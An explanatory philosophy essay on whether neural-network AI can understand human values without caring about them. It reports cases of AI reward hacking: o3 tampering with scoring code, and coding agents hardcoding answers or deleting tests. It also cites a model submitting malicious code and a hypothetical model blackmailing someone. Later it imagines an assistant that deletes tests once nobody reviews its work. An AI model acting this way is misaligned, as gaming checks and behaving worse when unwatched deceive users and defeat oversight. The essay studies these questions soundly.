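# Whether an AI can know human values without caring about them if it has no separate goal module

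## What it means to know a value without caring about it

According to an old argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a machine could understand human values perfectly and still not care about them. The people who first made the argument mostly pictured AI as a program with a goal written into it, stored apart from its knowledge of the world. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which learn from data and store their knowledge and their tendencies to act together in one large set of numbers. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the argument applies to these systems.

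A system knows a value, in the sense used here, if it has information about what people value in a form it can use, for example to answer questions or predict people's judgments. This requires no feeling or consciousness. To care about a value is to be moved by it when choosing what to do. A person can easily know a value without caring about it, as when a con artist knows what a victim treasures and uses that knowledge in the con. It is harder to say what "being moved" means for a machine, and much of the disagreement is about that.

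Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant to make some software's failing automatic tests pass. (A test is a short program that runs the software and checks the result.) The assistant can repair the software, or it can delete the tests so that none fail. If someone asks whether the programmer would want the tests deleted, the assistant says no and explains that the tests are there to show whether the software works. So it knows what the programmer values, but it might still delete the tests.

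Real systems do similar things. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, describes OpenAI's o3 model tampering with scoring code and looking up answers that the scoring system had already computed. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its actions were fine. METR found such cheating in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and in every run of one task from another collection.

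Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested something closer to the invented case in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder where the agent could edit the test files. On the 145 clearly posed problems, agents from three companies wrote the expected answers into their code in 0% to 2.1% of cases. On the nine problems with faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, they did so in 22% to 44% of cases. Google's agent deleted the testing script a few times, but only when its solution was already correct. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to training in tidying up after itself, so an agent can delete tests for an innocent reason.

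### The textbook agent

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers a model in which knowing and caring are plainly different things. Its textbook agent has a probability function P, which gives the chance of each outcome s if the agent takes action a, and a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The agent works out the expected utility of every available action and picks the action with the highest:

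EU(a) = Σ P(s given a) × U(s), summed over all outcomes s

Everything the agent knows goes into P, including what it knows about people. Everything it cares about goes into U. Here is the coding assistant as an agent of this kind, with made-up numbers and two alternative utility functions:

| Outcome | Chance if it repairs | Chance if it deletes | U₁ (working software) | U₂ (no failing tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
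| Software works, tests pass, programmer pleased | 0.7 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Software still broken, tests fail, programmer knows it | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Software still broken, tests gone, programmer angry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

With U₁, repairing scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and deleting scores 0, so the agent repairs. With U₂, repairing scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and deleting scores 10, so it deletes. Both calculations use the same probabilities, so both agents are equally certain that deleting will anger the programmer, but U₂ gives that anger no weight.

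A change in an agent's utilities can alter its choice even if it still ranks the outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5 and walking dry without it 10, then taking it has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, leaving it at home is better, by 4.4 to 4. So on this model, what an agent cares about includes how much it prefers one outcome to another. Only multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, is sure to leave every choice unchanged.

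Engineers could build a machine directly on this plan. Such a system is factored, meaning that its world model (P), its planner (the search for the best action) and its goal (U) are separate parts, and someone could replace any one of them and keep the others. The place that holds U is called a goal slot, but the mathematics does not require one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that contemporary decision theorists usually treat utility as a measure of what an agent prefers. An agent can have preferences that a utility function would describe without storing that function anywhere. It is easy to mistake a system that behaves as if it had a U for one that contains a U, but an engineer can replace U only in the second kind.

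### The genie argument

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, applied the factored picture in "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013). He imagines summoning a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, wishing for his values to be fulfilled, and getting a heap of ashes. The machine must have been smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, or it would not be a superintelligence, and nobody built it to hate him. The remaining possibility is that it understood what he meant but its understanding played no role in its goals.

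Bensinger was answering people who argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous is clever enough to know what its programmers meant, so they need only tell it to do what they mean. He replied that programmers write the utility function, U, into an early version of the machine, when neither they nor the machine understand human values well. As the machine grows more capable, its P improves until it contains an excellent account of what the programmers really wanted. Its U doesn't change, because the agent judges every option by the U it already has, including the option of rewriting U.

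Adding an instruction such as "once you understand human values, adopt them" does not solve this problem. Programmers have to write that instruction in code too, using a description of human values that the early machine can work with, and any error in the description becomes part of what the machine pursues. The machine in Bensinger's scenario pursues exactly the function its programmers gave it, unlike the genie suggested by the essay's title, which understands an order but doesn't care about it. The problem is that the function differs from what the programmers meant.

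The essay followed up Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which makes the point about goals with a wish-granting machine rather than an AI. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the machine to increase her distance from the building's center, and it blows up the building. In a note he added in May 2024, Yudkowsky rejected the reading that he had expected AI systems to be bad at understanding human values. He wrote that his point concerned how much one has to get right for an AI to *want* the right thing. If he is correct about that, the skill of current language models at answering questions about human values does not refute him, because in the terms of the textbook agent it is evidence about P.

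The genie illustrates a more general claim, the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a brilliant planner might have no aim except to count the grains of sand on one island. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

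The thesis draws partly on David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom thinks the thesis holds even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because an agent with a strong enough desire for something else could still act against those beliefs.

These arguments concern which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a possible combination of intelligence and goal need not be easy to build. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states more explicitly that at least one such agent exists in the space of designs, but that particular designs may be incompatible with some goals. Its example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can pursue only functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and that nobody could easily redirect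 toward making diamonds. A trained neural network is also a particular design, so the orthogonality thesis could be true without settling whether the methods that AI companies use produce networks that know human values without caring about them.

### What a trained network contains

A language model's behavior comes from training, not from a list of instructions that someone wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and that each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, to improve its performance. When text comes in, each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before. The activations change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after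 training. The coding assistant's knowledge that programmers want their tests kept therefore consists in its weights producing activations that lead to a suitable answer when the question comes up, rather than in a sentence stored in a file.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict how a text continues, using a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum discussions. It learns much of what it knows about human values at this stage. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he has been pursuing the same job. To continue the story well, a network has to model what each of them believes and wants. Pretraining doesn't favor decent characters over others, so a network that predicts well can continue the thoughts of a careful engineer or of one who deletes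 the tests.

Post-training then makes some responses more likely than others. Developers may train the network on examples to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalizes outputs they don't. The reward can come from human judgments or from an automatic check, such as whether a program gives correct results. METR notes that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever strategies earn high reward. In the invented case, a check that only counts failing tests would reward deleting the tests as much as fixing the code.

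Post-training usually adjusts the same weights in which pretraining stored knowledge. No line of code in the finished network holds a goal, and developers don't set aside a block of weights for one. The training program contains a formula for scoring the network's outputs, but the finished network runs without it. A user's instructions reach the network as text and pass through the same weights as any other text. *The persona selection model*, a short account for general readers by Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, describes AI assistants as "grown" and contrasts them with normal software. AI assistants are entangled systems, in which the same weights carry both knowledge and tendencies to act.

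This does not show that they have no goals. Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly refines a character, the Assistant, whose replies the network has learned to produce. They leave open whether post-training also gives the network goals of its own beyond producing plausible text.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

If you find the utility function U in a textbook agent, you know where its goal is stored, what makes it care about that goal, and how it can know a value without acting on it. In a neural network, you have to answer these three questions separately.

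Whether a system has a separate part for its goals is a question about its construction. Developers do not build such a part into a language model, though training could conceivably produce something that works like one.

A system without a separate goal module can still have different internal states for knowing a value and caring about it, because one set of weights can produce many patterns of activation. The pattern that lets the coding assistant recognize the programmer's wishes may also make it more likely to attempt a repair, or a different pattern may have that effect. Researchers would have to examine the assistant's internal states to find out.

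Comparing what a system can correctly identify as the right action with what it does shows whether its behavior can differ from its knowledge. The o3 results suggest that it can, at least sometimes, but they do not show why. METR asked its question after o3 had made its plan, so the model may have had a competing goal, or it may have had the relevant knowledge and not used it while planning. Good behavior is no easier to interpret. A textbook agent with U₁ repairs the software every time, but it still has a goal slot into which someone could write U₂. A system may also behave well throughout training and then, in unfamiliar situations, keep its skills while pursuing something other than the intended goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

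There are four views on what separates caring about a value from knowing it. One holds that the distinction requires a separate store of goals, so Bensinger's argument does not apply to a system without one. The deflationary view is that caring about a value is just reliably acting in keeping with it. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role in relation to inputs, other states and actions, so for them caring is any internal state that plays the right role, wherever it is in the network. The fourth view is that a network with no goal module can still know a value without caring about it, since training may connect its knowledge of the value to the answers it gives but not to what it does.

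## The view that the distinction needs a separate store of goals

Bensinger writes that the genie knows what he wants but doesn't care, and he can locate the knowledge in the machine's world model and the indifference in its utility function. A language model has no separate utility function, so some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that the argument doesn't apply to it. They reason that if nothing in the network stores goals separately from knowledge, no part of it could be missing or wrong while the knowledge is complete.

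### Beliefs that no part of a network holds

Philosophers had a similar argument about beliefs long before language models existed. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked what would follow if human memory worked like the neural networks that connectionists use to model the mind. People ordinarily treat beliefs as separate items that someone can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People also assume that a belief can have an effect on one occasion and none on another. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity.

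They built a small system that doesn't fit it. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence went in as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what it has, so "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The training set held ten truths, such as "fish have gills", and six falsehoods, such as "cats have fins". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood. The network then correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

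Network A has the information that dogs have fur and can use it, but no weight or unit in it stands for "dogs have fur". Fewer than a hundred numbers store all sixteen sentences, and each number affects the answers to many of them. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network, B, on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". A database would have needed only one extra entry, but B's weights differed from A's throughout, and nothing in B corresponded to the new sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of one sentence helped to produce a given answer. They argue that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

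Ramsey and colleagues write that the argument extends to desires. In one of their examples, Alice goes to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire could have brought her there. People assume that there is a fact about which one did. Similarly, when the coding assistant deletes the failing tests, someone might explain that it wanted a clean test report more than it wanted working software. If Ramsey and colleagues are right, that explanation makes sense only if the two wants are separate states, either of which could have been active without the other. In a network like A, the same weights would carry both wants, along with everything the assistant knows about programmers. An engineer can change U without changing P, but nobody could change what this assistant wants without also changing what it knows.

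This argument goes further than a critic of Bensinger needs, which creates a problem for the critic. It rules out beliefs as well as desires, so it can't show that a network that knows human values must also care about them. It still allows the kind of knowing that Network A has, which is information the system can use to answer questions. A system could have that information and still not act on it.

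The argument is also conditional, applying only to networks that spread their information widely and whose individual units have no clear meaning. Ramsey and colleagues admit that if someone found a hidden, separate code for each belief, their argument would be in serious trouble. They reject two candidates for such a code. The first, a pattern of activation, lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The second, a lasting disposition to produce that pattern, isn't separable from the dispositions to produce all the others.

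The point about activations counts less against caring than against belief. When the coding assistant chooses what to do, one state in it might represent what the programmer wants while another pushes it toward deleting the tests. Both states could be activations that last a fraction of a second.

Other philosophers deny that the lack of a separate store of goals would show that there are no goals. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate the everyday picture of tables and chairs, but that this doesn't mean there are none. Bogdan (2015) denies that everyday psychology implies any particular layout of the mind. He describes it as a practice that people evolved for sharing information about one another. If he is right, saying that an AI doesn't care is not a claim about its internal structure, so facts about that structure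 can't refute the statement by themselves.

### Goals as descriptions of behavior

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) raise a related objection to the fear that an AI will scheme, pretending to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power for its own. One argument for expecting this is that many more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to be honestly helpful, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope answer that far more functions memorize the training examples and fail on new ones than generalize, so the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will memorize and fail on new examples, when in fact they usually generalize well.

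A defender of counting might reply that it works for goals even though it fails for behavior. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested treating possibilities as equally likely only at the level that explains the rest, and perhaps an AI's goal explains its behavior. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals explain behavior "goal realism" and connect it with the goal slot. Their alternative, "goal reductionism", is that an AI learns a collection of habits triggered by different situations, and a "goal" is a label that people may find useful for summing up those habits. Belrose later called this part of the argument "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still accepted some form of counting, so the pair's case against scheming can survive without it.

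Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a goal slot, and quote the researcher Beren Millidge on how inefficient it is to keep goals separate. They also argue that a system with a slot might not pursue the goal in it. Their example is a program that plans a hospital's operations. A language model proposes N plans, a second network estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice suit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The program's behavior also depends on what sort of plans the language model tends to propose, even though it looks like a machine for avoiding lawsuits.

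They then imagine raising N enormously. They argue that the program still wouldn't choose a plan to blackmail the administration into canceling all surgery, because the second network has only learned which features distinguished safe plans from risky ones in the past. The program would instead choose a strange plan that happened to score extremely well on those features, such as one in which the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

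This shows that the part of a system that scores plans may not hold the goal of the whole system. But it is odd support for the idea that caring needs a separate store. The planner has such a store, since an engineer could replace the lawsuit estimator without changing the language model. If a system can have a separate store and not pursue what is in it, then the store is not the same thing as a goal, and a system might also have a goal without one.

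The language model in the planner presumably also knows that hospitals want their patients treated, and would say so if asked, but the cleaning plan still wins. The planner therefore has the knowledge and doesn't act on it, which is bad for a patient who needs surgery even though no part of the system has schemed. The prediction about blackmail is also less general than it looks, because it depends on a scorer that matches patterns. A scorer that worked out the consequences of each plan, as the textbook agent does, might rate blackmail very highly.

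Belrose and Pope's other example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether such a frog is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where frogs live, black dots are often flies, so both aims bring in the same food and natural selection cannot favor one. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, think the frog never had a precise goal for selection to get right. In their view, evolution only had to produce an animal that does the right thing in the situations it is likely to meet, which is easier than instilling a precise goal, and AI training has the same task. They write that an AI that behaves well in those situations is aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice".

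The word "likely" is important here, because whether the frog will snap at anything but a fly matters if someone puts it in a laboratory and flicks black pellets past it. Belrose and Pope accept in a footnote that an agent's goal can't change unless its behavior would also change in some possible scenario. By that standard, two AI systems can behave identically throughout training and still have different goals, as long as they would behave differently in some other situation. For example, one coding assistant might always keep the programmer's tests, while another might keep them only when deleting them wouldn't raise its score.

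Goal reductionism therefore allows for a system that knows a value without caring about it. Such a system could answer questions about the value correctly but habitually act in ways that conflict with it. Belrose and Pope disagree with Bensinger mainly about how likely this is. They expect an AI to keep doing the kinds of things shown in its training data, though they grant that nobody knows which patterns in the data it will follow in unfamiliar situations.

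They also suggest that anyone who is a reductionist in general, and thinks that complex things consist only of simpler ones, should be a reductionist about goals. That may be right, but a reductionist can reduce a goal to the mechanism that produces the behavior as easily as to the behavior itself. Physicists, for example, reduced temperature to the motion of molecules inside a gas, not to a summary of thermometer readings.

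Belrose and Pope anticipate this objection. They argue that behavior is probably the more basic level, because goals can't change without some change in possible behavior. But a network's possible behavior can't change unless something in the network changes, so by the same reasoning the weights are more basic still. They add that changes in the outside world may alter an agent's goals even if its brain stays the same. That is a reason to include the surroundings in an account of goals, but not a reason to leave out the mechanism.

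The absence of a separate store of goals in today's language models also doesn't refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about which minds are possible. Most of the practical worry is about what companies are likely to build next, and how they build AI now does matter for that. But people can have this worry without assuming that an AI has a separate store of goals. Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, denies that he assumes this.

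### Learning facts and morals together

Knowing and caring might also be hard to separate because a system learns both in the same way. The philosopher Peter Railton proposes something like this in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He notes that if engineers add ethics to a finished intelligence as an extra part, they can presumably remove it without harming the rest. But the ability to respond well to evidence and the ability to respond well to ethical considerations may come from the same source, in which case removing one could seriously damage the other.

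Part of his evidence comes from infants. Other people are the most important part of a baby's surroundings, so a baby learning to predict the world has to learn what those people want and believe. By nine months, infants can work out others' goals from their behavior. Children of three or four will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harmful.

Railton also cites research finding that psychopaths, unlike the cold masterminds of popular imagination, have serious deficits in attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing harm to themselves as well as to others. He grants that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but says they succeed by exploiting a community of trust and shared knowledge. He thinks that building such a community takes other qualities. He compares self-driving cars that pool their driving data with cars that each use their own data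 to get ahead of the others.

Most of this connects intelligence with understanding people. Railton describes sensitivity to ethics as a capacity to "detect and respond appropriately to" ethically relevant features, which covers both knowing and caring. But he separates the two when he explains how an artificial system might have this sensitivity without human feelings. It would need to be good at modeling other people's inner states, and also to give their goals weight of their own in its decisions. The need to predict people pushes a learner toward the modeling, but a con artist can model people well without giving their goals that weight.

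Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answers Railton in a similar way. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can agree that a superintelligence would be superb at moral reasoning and would write excellent ethics papers, but might still have no motive to act on its conclusions. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it would judge any change of goal by whether it led to more paperclips, as Bensinger's machine judges changes by its own existing goal. Dung argues that to undermine the thesis, one would have to show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. A generous reading of Railton is that he proposes such a dependence, but his evidence about infants and psychopaths doesn't establish it for machines.

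Dung finds some evidence against this view in reinforcement learning. Engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including a video-game score, and some game-playing systems have ended up moving in circles indefinitely because that earned points. He treats the reward function as the system's final goal, which is questionable because the network may have learned to pursue something else. Still, the same training methods produce skilled systems that do very different things, which is most of what his argument requires. The larger gap, as he acknowledges, is that playing a video game is a narrow skill, and nobody knows whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could come from an equally wide range of rewards. He also thinks the point may not apply to systems that learn in other ways.

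Another argument that knowing leads to caring does not depend on the AI's architecture. Strong moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward internalism, though it also has weaker forms. If the strong form is true and there are moral facts that a superintelligence would know, it seems the machine would have to want to act on them.

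Dung replies that internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgment. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the strong internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. "This is not comforting," Dung writes. The machine would still have had all the information it needed about what people value, whatever one calls its judgments.

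Even if a system learns facts and values in one process, either may later change without the other. Someone can learn to read from the Bible and acquire a faith from it, then lose the faith but still be able to read. AI companies rely on this kind of separation when they train a model to refuse to explain how to make a bomb. The training changes what the model does with its knowledge but doesn't reliably erase it, so users who get around the refusal can sometimes obtain the instructions.

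### Choosing words and the frame problem

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. He starts from how they write. A language model builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing among likely continuations of the text so far. It learned what is likely from human authors, who mostly wrote things their readers would accept as both true and decent. In his view, the model therefore selects for correctness and goodness at once, with no separate step for consulting values.

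Heylighen gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is". He writes that endings such as "OK" are so improbable that they are "practically certain not to occur". A language model asked for a system that maximizes paperclip production might suggest new materials and molecular techniques, but Heylighen puts the probability that it will suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero.

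Heylighen also argues that a machine that kept values apart from knowledge could not be very intelligent, because of the frame problem. The term originally referred to a puzzle in logic about how to describe an action's effects without listing everything the action leaves unchanged. Heylighen uses it more broadly, to mean that nothing can examine every possibility that might matter. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to consider, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. For a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

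Heylighen argues that the textbook agent would never finish its calculation. His example is an agent that tries to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. Its list would include rust, termites, nesting birds and meteorites, and replacing wood with metal to stop the termites would create more rust to deal with. Living things avoid this problem because their values direct their attention to what matters before they start to calculate. He argues that language models avoid it because they absorbed human values along with human knowledge.

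Heylighen is right that no machine can do the full calculation and that any real one needs some way to judge what is relevant. But that judgment doesn't have to be moral. People with opposed aims can find the same fact relevant, as when a burglar and a homeowner both notice an unlocked window. Chess programs estimate how promising a position is and spend little time on bad ones. These estimates are values in Heylighen's broad sense of systematic preferences, but they have nothing to do with human welfare.

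He does point out that shortcuts like those used in chess are hard to apply to other subjects. A general sense of relevance needs a source, and for language models that source was people. This is a good reason to expect the models to have many human concerns, and to doubt that training on human text will produce a single-minded paperclip maximizer. It doesn't settle whether those concerns govern what a model does or only what it detects.

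How likely a model is to write a harmful sentence also depends on who seems to be speaking. If the preceding text presents the speaker as a fanatic in a thriller, other endings to "Killing innocent people is" become likely. In an ordinary conversation the model will say that killing is wrong, but this doesn't show that it cares, because Bensinger's genie would say the same without caring about human values.

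Models' behavior is a better test, and it includes actions that Heylighen's argument makes very unlikely, such as the tampering with scoring code that METR found in o3. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. People seldom recommend either in writing. But reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever earns reward, even if it was rare in the original text, and training on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Heylighen himself warns that forcing a model to maximize a single measure would lead it to exploit loopholes. Developers already do this to some extent when they reward models for passing automatic checks.

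Elsewhere in the paper, Heylighen writes that models need guardrails, that users may get around them, and that a model trying to save its user's job might dig up incriminating material to blackmail the user's boss. Nobody would need a guardrail against blackmail if harmful continuations were practically certain not to occur. His more modest conclusion is that the real difficulty is getting language models to apply the ethical values they have learned. This fits the record better, but it implies that a model can learn a value and fail to apply it. Heylighen's account of word selection offers no way to tell whether such a model lacked the motive or just didn't use what it knew.

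## The view that consistently acting on a value is caring about it

Suppose the coding assistant deletes the tests even though it could have said that the programmer wanted them. It may have had no motive to keep them, or it may have had the motive but not used what it knew. A deflationist thinks these explanations differ only in what they predict the assistant will do. If a one-line reminder of the programmer's wishes makes it keep the tests next time, it hadn't been using what it knew. If it deletes them despite the reminder, it doesn't care. On this view, someone who knew what the assistant would do in every such case would know whether it cares.

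A deflationist can agree with Bensinger about the genie, which leaves a heap of ashes and so plainly doesn't care about the person who made the wish. On this view, a system can also know a value without caring about it, because answering questions about a value is different behavior from acting on it. The deflationist only denies that a system could reliably act on a value without caring about it.

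### Behavior instead of "true" caring

Beren Millidge, the researcher whom Belrose and Pope quoted against goal slots, made a tentative case for this view in 2025. People often ask whether a well-behaved AI truly cares about human values or just mimics them. Millidge compares this to the debate over whether language models truly understand anything, because neither question has an obvious test. He suggests that researchers stop talking about "caring" and "wanting" and discuss only behavior and the functions that shape it. These are the reward function, which scores what a system does, and the value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. He suspects that human wanting seems special mainly because people can see how the machine works but not how they themselves work.

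Millidge would still let people worry that an AI only mimics caring, as long as they predict how, in some situation, it would act differently from an AI that cares. This is good advice whatever caring turns out to be. He also claims that the reward model an AI system learns essentially defines what the AI wants. This claim is weaker, because the system may have learned to pursue something else.

A blunter version appears in the discussion under *The Dissolution of AI Safety*, Roko's post against older arguments about AI risk. One reader objected that a person can study Buddhist ethics without caring about following it. The reply was that a language model is a memoryless text generator. Its weights are fixed and its activations vanish when the output ends, so no hidden state persists that could conflict with what it writes. If its text consistently reflects human value judgments, it cares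 "in the only way it is possible for a text generator to care".

The point about memory is wrong. Other commenters noted that a model keeps intermediate results while it writes, that these affect later words, and that it can recompute them when it rereads the text. One added that a model can say dogs are cute because it was instructed to imitate a sociopath who wants to seem nice. But the deflationist view doesn't depend on the point about memory. The same discussion includes an imaginary machine that creates a copy of Satan, ranks possible sentences by how much he would like them, and prints only sentences near the bottom of the list. For a deflationist, the Satan inside doesn't make the machine bad. A critic in the thread replied that an inner motive can exist even if it is powerless, and that people should try to measure its influence.

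Another commenter described two men. One is illiterate and lives a simple life that happens to comply with every law, though he couldn't explain what the law is. The other has studied the law exhaustively so that he can commit as many crimes as possible, including bribery, theft and arson. The commenter asked which of them understands the law. Only the second clearly does, and his crimes show that he doesn't care about it.

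The illiterate man is a harder case for a deflationist. He complies with the law every day, but perhaps only because it has never forbidden anything he likes doing. Suppose the government bans goats and he owns one. If he gives up the goat when a neighbor tells him about the ban, he has some respect for the law, and if he keeps it, he probably never respected the law. His record before the ban is the same in both cases, so a deflationist who wants to tell them apart has to consider what the man would do as well as what he has done.

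### Patterns in behavior

The best-known version of this view is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. DeVita quotes his instructions for it in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* You decide to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. You are describing it as a textbook agent with a P and a U, without claiming that it stores either one. If you assume that the coding assistant wants working software, you will predict that it will fix the code. If it keeps deleting tests instead, you will predict its behavior better by assuming that it wants a clean test report.

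These predictions can succeed only if the behavior has some order. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends what he calls mild realism, which treats beliefs as real patterns in behavior. He compares them to centers of gravity, which are more than useful fictions but are not objects that push other objects around. A doughnut's center of gravity is in the hole, so taking the doughnut apart won't reveal it. If a goal is like that, a neural network's lack of a goal module is no reason to think it has no goals.

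*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies interpretationism, a view of this kind, to language models. An interpretationist holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald count an explanation as good if its predictions are accurate enough, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to work out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails the second criterion, since nobody can say independently when the apple wants this. Saying that a friend buys coffee because she wants some does well on all three. Atomic physics would in principle predict her behavior more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

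They argue that language models are more like the friend than the apple. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may generate text saying that Lu holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of this text would involve the training data and a huge number of weights, but "it believes that Lu is a French history professor" is short and predicts much of the same text. The belief doesn't have to explain everything the model does, just as a person's shivers and slips of the tongue don't show that she has no beliefs.

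This tolerance for exceptions makes it hard to say what o3 wants. On the tasks where METR rarely caught it cheating, an interpretationist could say that o3 wants to do what the user intends and treat the cheating as a slip. On the task where it cheated every time, that description gets every prediction wrong, and "it wants a high score" predicts its behavior much better. An interpretationist can attribute a bad desire as easily as a good one, so the view is no more reassuring than the AI's behavior.

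The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds a related view, but he counts dispositions to feel and reason as well as to act. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), he writes that having an attitude is, at root, "to live a certain way". Someone who values her marriage will say so if asked, put time into working through its tensions, compromise her career for it if necessary, and feel alarmed if her husband seems to grow distant. To value the marriage is to fit this pattern well enough. The pattern also covers what she would do in situations that never arise.

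Schwitzgebel doesn't think it matters what produces the pattern. He imagines aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, daydream about going home with a load of it, and praise one another for similar trades. Most people would say that these aliens value molybdenum more than gold, without first examining their biology. He also imagines a woman named Andi who has the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in her brain in whatever way a rival theory of belief requires. But when asked how tall giraffes are at birth, she guesses three feet, and she is surprised to hear the right answer. It would be odd to insist that she believed it all along. It would be just as odd to insist that a system values a goal stored in a slot that has no effect on the rest of the system.

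People often fit such a pattern only partly. Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) gives the example of a dieter who reaches for the chocolate cake while telling himself that he shouldn't eat it. Schwitzgebel calls this an in-between case, in which it isn't quite right to say either that the dieter wants the cake or that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel would presumably also call it an in-between case when an assistant explains why the tests matter and then deletes them on half its jobs. That describes the assistant fairly, but a programmer can't use it to predict whether the assistant will delete the tests on the next job.

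### Three versions of the view

Deflationists say that a system cares about a value if it "reliably" or "consistently" acts on it, and these words can mean at least three things. The weakest version of the view requires only that the system has acted on the value so far. A stronger version requires that the system would act on the value in every situation it is likely to meet. The strongest requires that it would do so in every possible situation, including those that never arise.

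Imagine three coding assistants that have each done 10,000 jobs without deleting any tests. A person reviewed the changes after each job. Assistant A would keep the tests under any circumstances. Assistant B would delete failing tests if it knew that nobody would review its work, and the company plans to stop reviewing overnight jobs next month. Assistant C would delete them only if it had complete control of the company's computers and nobody could ever undo what it did, which is very unlikely.

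| Does it care about keeping the tests? | Observed behavior | Likely situations | Full dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant B | Yes | No | No |
| Assistant C | Yes | Yes | No |

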